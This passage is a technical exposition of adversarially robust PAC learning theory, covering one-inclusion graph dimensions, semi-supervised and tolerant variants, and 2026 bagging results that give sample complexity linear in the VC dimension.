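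A small example needs only two triples if the adversary can now move both aᵢ and bᵢ to uᵢ. Suppose it can also move uᵢ to aᵢ or bᵢ, so that no classifier is robust at uᵢ and uᵢ never appears in a dataset. For n = 2, no dataset contains both a₁ and b₁, because u₁ would need two labels. Datasets that repeat an example have no edges. The other four are {a₁, a₂}, {a₁, b₂}, {b₁, b₂} and {b₁, a₂}. An edge joins each to the next and the last to the first, so the graph is a square. For example, the edge between {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, b₂} represents a learner that has seen a₁ and must label u₂.

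An orientation settles each of these cases in advance by giving every edge a direction. The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing edge. The learner would get each of those examples wrong if it trained on the rest of the dataset. Montasser and colleagues count examples instead of edges because one bad perturbation is enough for a robust error. The learner's expected robust risk after n − 1 examples is at most the largest adversarial out-degree divided by n. In the square, directing all the edges the same way round gives every dataset an out-degree of 1, so the bound is 1/2. No orientation does better, because there are as many edges as datasets.

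With m triples and n = m, the square becomes an m-dimensional cube. It has 2^m datasets and m·2^(m−1) edges, so the average out-degree is m/2 under any orientation, and the bound is at least 1/2 for every m. But in the counterexample to local learners, the perturbation sets of aᵢ and bᵢ do not overlap, so the graph has no edges, which is why a learner that knows U needs no examples.

The orientation with the smallest maximum adversarial out-degree gives a learner that is close to optimal for every class and every perturbation map. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the best that any learner can achieve with n. The proof turns an arbitrary learner into an orientation. For each dataset of 2n examples, the learner trains on n random draws from it. An example's edges point towards the dataset if the learner's probability of making a robust error on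 that example, given that the draws missed it, is below 1/2.

An edge cannot be assigned to both of the neighbouring datasets it joins. The datasets differ in only one example each, so the learner behaves the same way on both when the draws miss those examples. Its prediction at the shared perturbation must then be wrong at least half the time for one of the two labels, +1 or −1. Every outgoing edge therefore corresponds to an example on which the learner errs at least half the time, so a learner with low risk yields an orientation with a low out-degree. One factor of two comes from the threshold of 1/2, and the other from the probability, also at least 1/2, that n draws miss a given example.

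### A dimension for robust learnability

Let G be the largest n for which the global graph on datasets of size n has a finite subgraph where every orientation leaves some dataset with an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. A class is robustly learnable under U, in the realizable setting, if and only if G is finite. The sample complexity is at least of order G/ε and at most of order

(G/ε)·log²(G/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

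If n is larger than G, some orientation keeps every out-degree below n/3, so n − 1 examples give an expected robust risk of at most 1/3. Boosting then lowers the risk to ε, as in the 2019 result. In the agnostic setting, the upper bound on sample complexity is of order G/ε², again with a squared logarithmic factor.

G correctly characterizes learnability in cases where the earlier measures failed. When the adversary can replace any input with any other, the graph has no edges for n > 1, so G is at most 1 even if the VC dimension is infinite. In the 2019 example of touching balls, the graph contains cubes of every dimension, so G is infinite, although the class cannot give both labels to even one whole perturbation set. Montasser and colleagues also considered halfspaces through the origin in infinitely many dimensions, with an adversary who can change every coordinate except the first j.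 The VC dimension is infinite, but a learner can discard the corruptible coordinates and learn a halfspace in j dimensions, so about j examples suffice.

G is hard to compute directly because it involves every orientation of graphs whose vertices are whole datasets. The general estimates available in 2022 came from the older sample bounds, which imply that, up to logarithms, G is at most d·d* and at most the VC dimension of the robust loss class. The new theory therefore settled which problems are learnable but did not improve the general dependence on d.

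Montasser and colleagues conjectured that G is at most a constant times the VC dimension d for every perturbation map, which would make the sample complexity nearly linear in d. Montasser proved the conjecture in August 2026.

They also proposed a simpler measure, the full-degree dimension. It is the largest n for which the global graph has a finite subgraph where every example in every dataset has an edge. The definition does not involve orientations, and without an adversary the dimension equals the VC dimension. They conjectured that it determines the sample complexity up to factors that depend only on ε and δ.

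Another conjecture is that the robust shattering dimension, which gave the 2019 lower bound, can stay bounded while G grows without limit. A robustly shattered set of points corresponds to a cube in the global graph. Full degree requires only a pseudo-cube, where every example still has an edge but the datasets need not form a cube. The same distinction matters in ordinary learning with many labels, where Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that learnability is determined by the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, which is based on pseudo-cubes, and not by the Natarajan dimension, which is based on cubes.

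### What unlabelled examples can replace

In the triples where both aᵢ and bᵢ can reach uᵢ, a learner knows the label of every natural input in advance, but not which ones occur. If aᵢ occurs and bᵢ does not, uᵢ should be labelled +1, and an unlabelled copy of aᵢ shows this as well as a labelled one.

*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) turned this observation into a general theorem. Its measure, VC_U, is the largest number of inputs whose entire perturbation sets the class can label in every possible way. The same measure had failed to characterize supervised learnability in 2019, but it does determine how many *labelled* examples a learner needs when unlabelled ones are available. In the realizable setting, (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, and nearly as many are necessary.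 The number of unlabelled examples is of the same order as the number of labelled examples a supervised learner would need.

The algorithm first uses the labelled examples to find a classifier with low ordinary error, ignoring the adversary. It then labels the unlabelled examples with this classifier and runs a supervised robust learner on the result.

The first stage needs few labels because some classifier in the class is robustly correct on the data, so it gives a single label to all of U(x) for essentially every x that occurs. The learner can therefore treat each classifier as undefined wherever it gives two labels within U(x). VC_U is the largest number of inputs that these partly defined classifiers can label in every possible way. If the first-stage classifier mislabels a fraction t of the inputs, the best robust classifier has a robust risk of at most t on the relabelled data. The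 second stage finds a classifier with a robust risk of at most t + ε on the same data. Switching back to the true labels adds at most another t, so the final robust risk is at most 2t + ε.

For m triples, VC_U is 0 and the robust shattering dimension is m. A supervised learner needs at least order m labelled examples, while the two-stage learner needs a constant number of labelled examples and order m unlabelled ones (at fixed ε and δ). m can be any number, so the saving in labels can be arbitrarily large, though the total amount of data is about the same. Attias and colleagues contrast this with ordinary PAC learning, where no such gap exists in the distribution-free model.

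The agnostic setting is less favourable. Let η be the best robust risk in the class. The first-stage classifier has an ordinary error of up to about η, so the best robust risk on the relabelled data can be 2η. Measured against the true labels, the risk can reach 3η. Attias and colleagues proved that about VC_U/ε² labelled examples suffice for a risk of 3η + ε. To reach η + ε, a learner needs at least on the order of D/ε² labelled examples, where D is the robust shattering dimension, so the advantage can disappear. With only on the order of VC_U labelled examples, no learner can guarantee a factor below 3/2 in front of η.

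Attias and Hanneke also studied regression, where predictions are real numbers, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (2022). They proved that a class is robustly learnable under any perturbation map, in both the realizable and agnostic settings, if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the largest number of points, each with its own threshold, such that for every pattern of "above" and "below" some function in the class follows the pattern by a margin of at least γ. Their proof uses sample compression, as the 2019 proof for classification did, and the size of the compression scheme depends on the fat-shattering dimension.

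### Easier goals with better rates

Other work kept the supervised problem but required less of the learner. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) considered a learner that receives n labelled training examples and a batch of n test inputs that the adversary has already perturbed. The learner only has to label that batch.

Suppose U(x) is a ball of radius r. The learner looks for a classifier in the class that is correct throughout the ball of radius r around each training input and constant throughout the ball of radius r around each perturbed test input. The original test input lies somewhere in the latter ball, so the classifier gives it the same label as the perturbed one. Every error on the perturbed batch is then an error on the original batch, which is an ordinary random sample. By Sauer's lemma, the class can label the 2n original inputs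 in at most (2n)^d ways. A labeling with more than εn errors has all of them in the test half of a random split with probability at most 2^(−εn). With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the batch is therefore at most

(d·log(2n) + log(1/δ))/n,

with logarithms to base 2. At d = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 this is about 12%. The 2019 bound can say nothing at that sample size, because d·d* can be much larger than n. The transductive guarantee even allows the adversary to perturb the training inputs.

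The learner competes only with the best classifier at radius 2r, because the adversary moves an input by up to r and the learner then requires a constant label within r of the perturbed input. If no classifier has zero robust risk at 2r, the error bound is twice the best robust risk at that radius, plus a term of order √(d/n). The learner also labels just one batch instead of producing a classifier for future use. In ordinary learning, one can convert such a method into a classifier by hiding each new input among held-out training inputs. This may not work here, because the adversary could concentrate on the one real test input, and the transductive guarantee limits only the average error over a batch that the adversary perturbs as a whole.

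Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner made a similar concession without needing a batch. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022), the adversary uses U, but the learner competes with the best robust risk in the class against a larger perturbation map V. When the perturbation sets are balls, their radii are r under U and (1 + α)r under V. This helps because the learner can round inputs. It chooses reference points so that every point of the space lies within αr of one, and moves each input to its nearest reference point before classifying it. A perturbation of x then ends up within (1 + α)r of x, so the classifier only has to be right at the reference points in that larger ball. The number of these points, k, is at most (1 + 1/α)^p times a constant raised to the power p. For α up to 1, the bound d·log(k)/ε for finite perturbation sets then becomes order d·p·log(1 + 1/α)/ε.

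Montasser credits *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), by the same three authors, with a bound of this form that has an additional d·log d in the numerator. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) that RERM itself is enough for classes that satisfy a geometric regularity condition, if the learner chooses its training radius at random.

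These rates are nearly linear in d but also grow with the input dimension p. For images with p = 3,072 and α = 0.1, the factor p·log(1 + 1/α) is about 7,400. It replaces the dual dimension d*, which is at most 2,047 when d = 10 and at most about 2.1 million when d = 20. Tolerance therefore improves the rate only for classes with a large dual dimension. It does not improve the rate for halfspaces, where d* = p.

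Tolerance also makes the guarantee trivial for some learnable data. For a single pair of the touching balls, some classifier has zero robust risk at radius r. At any larger radius, each ball extends into the other, where every classifier in the class gives the opposite label. The best robust risk at the larger radius is then 1, so even a learner that labels everything wrong meets the tolerant guarantee.

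## 2026: the number of examples is linear in the VC dimension

In August 2026, Montasser removed the dual VC dimension d* from the sample complexity without making the learner's goal any easier. In the realizable setting, his learner needs on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples for every class and every perturbation map, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. At d = 10, constants and logarithms aside, the factor that depends on the class falls from as much as 20,470 in the 2019 bound to 10. No learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning, where U(x) contains only x, already needs that many examples.

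### The bagging algorithm

The algorithm is a form of bagging, with RERM as the subroutine that trains each voter. It repeats the following steps N times, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ):

1. Pick a length t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on the draws and keep the classifier it returns.

The output is the majority vote of the N classifiers. If t is 400, for example, step 2 draws 400 times from the first 400 examples and misses any given example with probability 37%. The proof depends on these omissions, which make the classifiers differ.

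At d = 3, d* is at most 15, so the number of calls is at most a constant times 15, plus the term in log(1/δ). The 2019 learner makes about a billion calls at n = 1,000. The calls can also run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting can start only after the previous one finishes.

### Why the worst perturbation fools few voters

A single RERM output can have high robust risk because the adversary can pick whichever perturbation fools that classifier. To defeat a majority vote, the same perturbation has to fool half of the voters.

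Suppose first that the adversary must follow a fixed rule that assigns each input x one perturbation φ(x) in U(x). Learning against this adversary is ordinary learning with φ(x) as the input. The VC dimension is still at most d, and RERM makes no training errors because it is right on all of U(x) for every training input x. By classical theory, its expected error is at most of order (d/n)·log(n/d). This means that if we ran RERM on every training sample the distribution could produce, only a share of about (d/n)·log(n/d) of the resulting classifiers would err at φ(x) for an average test example.

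This holds for every rule φ, including the one that maps each x to the perturbation that fools the largest share of these classifiers. That rule depends on the distribution and on RERM, but not on any one training sample, so it counts as fixed. Even the worst perturbation therefore fools only a small share of the classifiers on average. The argument does not apply to a single classifier, because its worst perturbations depend on the sample that produced it.

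The six-input class from 2019 shows the difference. Let the data be uniform over x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and suppose RERM, given two examples, always returns a classifier that fails on two of these inputs. Every output has a robust risk of 1/2. But RERM can return the classifier that fails on x₁ and x₂ only if each example was x₃ or x₄, which has probability 1/4. The same holds for the other pairs. Since no two classifiers err at the same point, at most a quarter of the outputs misclassify any given perturbation, and their majority vote is always right.

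To remove the factor log(n/d), Montasser borrowed a recent result about ordinary learning. In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved that a majority vote of three classifiers, each with the fewest training errors, reaches the optimal expected error, which one such classifier cannot guarantee. If a share s of all possible classifiers errs at a point, a vote of three independent ones errs there with probability at most 3s², so the vote's expected error is at most three times the average of s². That average is at most a constant times d/n. Montasser credits this bound to Aden-Ali and colleagues and to *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026). By Markov's inequality, the fraction of test examples on which the share of fooled classifiers exceeds a level θ is then at most a constant times d/(θ²n).

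### From all possible samples to one

The learner has only one sample of n examples, so it resamples from them. To see how the resulting vote performs on new data, we leave out one example (x, y) and consider the vote over all possible sequences of n − 1 draws from the others. If this vote errs at some perturbation z of x, at least half of its members err at z.

With the example put back, n − 1 random draws from all n examples miss (x, y) with probability at least 1/e, or 37%. When they miss it, they are again random draws from the others. So at least 1/(2e), about 18%, of all the resampled classifiers err at z. The previous argument, applied to the uniform distribution over the n examples, shows that this can happen for at most order d examples, however large n is. A test example is one more random draw, so the expected robust risk is of order d/n.

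The random length t turns this average into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. For each t, the next training example can test the vote built from the first t, because it was not used to build it. Each of the first t + 1 examples is equally likely to come last, so the chance of an error on the last one is of order d/t. Summing over t from n/4 to n gives order d errors. A concentration argument that Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy published in 2023 then bounds the average robust risk of these votes by order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

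The remaining steps are to combine the members of all the votes into one pool and then select a smaller number of them at random. Montasser ran the argument with a stricter standard, under which a vote fails on an example if at most 7/8 of its members are right at some perturbation. If at most 3/4 of the whole pool is right at some perturbation of an example, then at least one in seven of the votes fail on that example. This therefore happens on at most seven times as many examples as an average vote fails on. In a random selection of order d* + log(1/δ) classifiers, the share that is right is within 1/8 of the pool's share at all points at once, so more than 5/8 of the selection is right wherever more than 3/4 of the pool is.

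Unlike the 2019 proof, this one does not count the training examples behind the voters, so d* affects only the number of RERM calls.

### Fewer than d* calls can fail

Three calls are enough in ordinary learning, but Montasser proved that robust learning can require d* calls, however many examples the learner has. For every d and every sample size, he constructed a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. The learner does not know which of these classes it has to learn and can find out only by calling RERM. If it makes at most d* − 1 calls, then for some class in the family its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. This holds even if the learner is improper and combines the returned classifiers in any way it likes.

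Take d = 1, so that d* = 3 and the learner can call RERM twice. Each point the adversary can present has a default label, and at most one classifier, the point's exception, gives it the opposite label. The default is +1 for perturbations of positive examples and −1 for perturbations of negative examples. Suppose RERM returns f₁ and f₂. Some point u has default +1 and exception f₁, and some point v has default −1 and exception f₂. Then f₁ labels both points −1, and f₂ labels both +1. Every other classifier, including the one with zero robust risk, labels u +1 and v −1.

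The learner may know that the two points need opposite labels, but it cannot tell from f₁ and f₂ which point needs which label. The input space consists of many copies of the same set of points, each shuffled independently, so training examples from other copies do not help. On a new copy, the adversary can almost always present u if the true label is +1 and v if it is −1. Whatever labels the learner gives the two points, it errs about half the time, averaged over the shuffling and the true label.

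With a third distinct classifier, the majority would always be right, because at most one of the three is the exception at any point. For general d, a point has up to 2^d − 1 exceptions. The construction of u and v works as long as the returned classifiers can be split into two groups of at most 2^d − 1 each, which is possible for d* − 1 classifiers but not for d*.

The full proof also has to rule out two ways the learner could succeed. First, RERM might return the classifier with zero robust risk, but the class is so large that this happens with probability below 1/1000. Second, RERM's choice among equally good classifiers might reveal something about the shuffling, but a few answers carry only limited information, and with enough copies almost none of it concerns the copy in the test example.

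Bagging settles one question that Montasser and colleagues raised in 2019, since it makes a number of calls polynomial in n, d and d*. The lower bound settles another by showing that if the sample size is polynomial in d, a number of calls polynomial in n and d alone is not enough, because d* can be exponential in d. At d = 10, a learner may need 2,047 calls. The bound does not apply to learners with direct access to the class, such as the 2022 learner based on the global one-inclusion graph.

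### A second proof, by counting

Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri published another proof in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* in September 2026. They obtained their results independently, before Montasser's paper appeared. Montasser used the AI models ChatGPT Pro and Codex while developing several of his ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri report that their main technical ideas came from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

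Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it keeps. The exact form of the method takes a vote over 2^n classifiers, one for each subset of the training set. They proved that this vote makes at most 60d leave-one-out errors on any sample that some classifier in the class fits robustly.

Let q be the number of these errors. For each one, fix a perturbation z of the omitted input at which the vote over the other examples is wrong. Half of all subsets omit the example, and at least half of those produce a classifier that errs at z. So for each of the q perturbations, at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that errs there. Averaged over all subsets, the number of perturbations at which the classifier errs is therefore at least q/4. This means at least 1/16 of the subsets produce classifiers that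 err at q/5 or more perturbations, since otherwise the average would be below q/4.

A classifier gives a pattern of right and wrong answers at the q perturbations. By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most (eq/d)^d such patterns when q is at least d, so some pattern with at least q/5 errors must come from at least 2^n / (16·(eq/d)^d) subsets.

But RERM is right at every perturbation of every example it keeps, so a subset whose classifier errs at z cannot contain the corresponding example. All the subsets behind this pattern omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(n − q/5) such subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

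2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d. For d = 1, these are 4,096 and about 2,610, and the gap widens as d or q grows. So q cannot exceed 60d.

The expected robust risk after n examples is therefore at most 60d/(n + 1). The constant is large, so at d = 10 the bound reaches 10% only at about 6,000 examples. For a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri also average over prefixes, but take a majority vote of the prefix votes instead of pooling all the classifiers. Their version with randomly chosen subsets needs order d* + log(n/δ) RERM calls for each of about 3n/4 prefixes, so Montasser's single pool needs far fewer calls.

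Either leave-one-out bound proves the 2022 conjecture of Montasser and colleagues that the dimension G is at most a constant times d. Suppose each edge of the global one-inclusion graph points towards the label that the vote trained on the shared examples gives to the perturbation. An example then has an outgoing edge only if the vote trained on the rest of its dataset gets it wrong, so no dataset has an adversarial out-degree above 60d. By the definition of G, every orientation gives some dataset an adversarial out-degree of at least G/3, so G is at most 180d.

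### The agnostic rate

The two papers differ most in the agnostic setting. Montasser plugged bagging into the 2019 reduction from agnostic to realizable learning. The robust risk then exceeds η, the best in the class, by at most order

√((d·log² n + log(1/δ))/n).

Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the logarithmic factors in n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess of their learner is at most a constant times

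√(η·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

This implies a sample complexity of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Both bounds match the known lower bounds for ordinary learning up to constants. The difference is greatest when η is small. At d = 10, n = 100,000 and η = 0.001, ignoring constants and the terms in δ, the first formula gives about 0.12 and the second about 0.0004.

Hanneke and Shaeiri achieve this by computing a score, the share of voters that output +1, and predicting +1 wherever the score reaches a threshold. They use about two thirds of the data to build the score and the rest to choose the threshold with the fewest robust errors. A plain majority vote would not achieve the same result. If half of the voters err at a perturbation, the vote can be wrong there every time, so its risk can be twice the voters' average.

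If the threshold is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the probability of a robust error on an example equals the largest share of voters that any one perturbation fools. The best threshold does at least as well as the average one, so a good threshold exists.

To bound that share, Hanneke and Shaeiri compare kept and omitted examples. On the kept ones, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier in the class. They then count errors at each example's fixed perturbation. The count on omitted examples minus the count on kept ones is a sum with random signs, which Rademacher complexity bounds by order √(dn). This bound alone gives an excess of order √(d/n). To get the factor η under the root, the proof ignores a small part of the loss on every example, which replaces √(dn) with a term that does not grow with n.

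### What else improves

The general bound is now stronger than several bounds for special cases. When each input has at most k perturbations, the factor log k disappears, but RERM alone no longer suffices. In tolerant learning, the bound no longer depends on the input dimension p or the tolerance α, and the learner no longer needs any tolerance. For halfspaces, order p examples are enough under every perturbation map, compared with about p² under the general 2019 bound. With a perfect attack oracle, the number of oracle calls falls from exponential to polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

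Hanneke and Shaeiri also showed that a proper learner succeeds when the class has a finite projection number. This number is the smallest k, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. Such a learner needs at most order (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples, with or without an adversary. The class on which every proper learner fails has an infinite projection number. Adding classifiers to the collection can make the fraction that dissents at each perturbation arbitrarily small, but no member of the class matches the majority everywhere.

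The new rates are for the worst-case distribution, so they do not contradict the 2018 Gaussian example. They also do not directly cover adversarial training. Both realizable proofs require a classifier to make no errors on any perturbation of its training examples. Exact RERM guarantees this, but adversarial training only approximates RERM and can miss some damaging perturbations. The number of voters is another obstacle, because d* is 3,072 even for halfspaces on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

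Neither paper reports experiments. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among networks, each adversarially trained on a random half of the data, would narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images.
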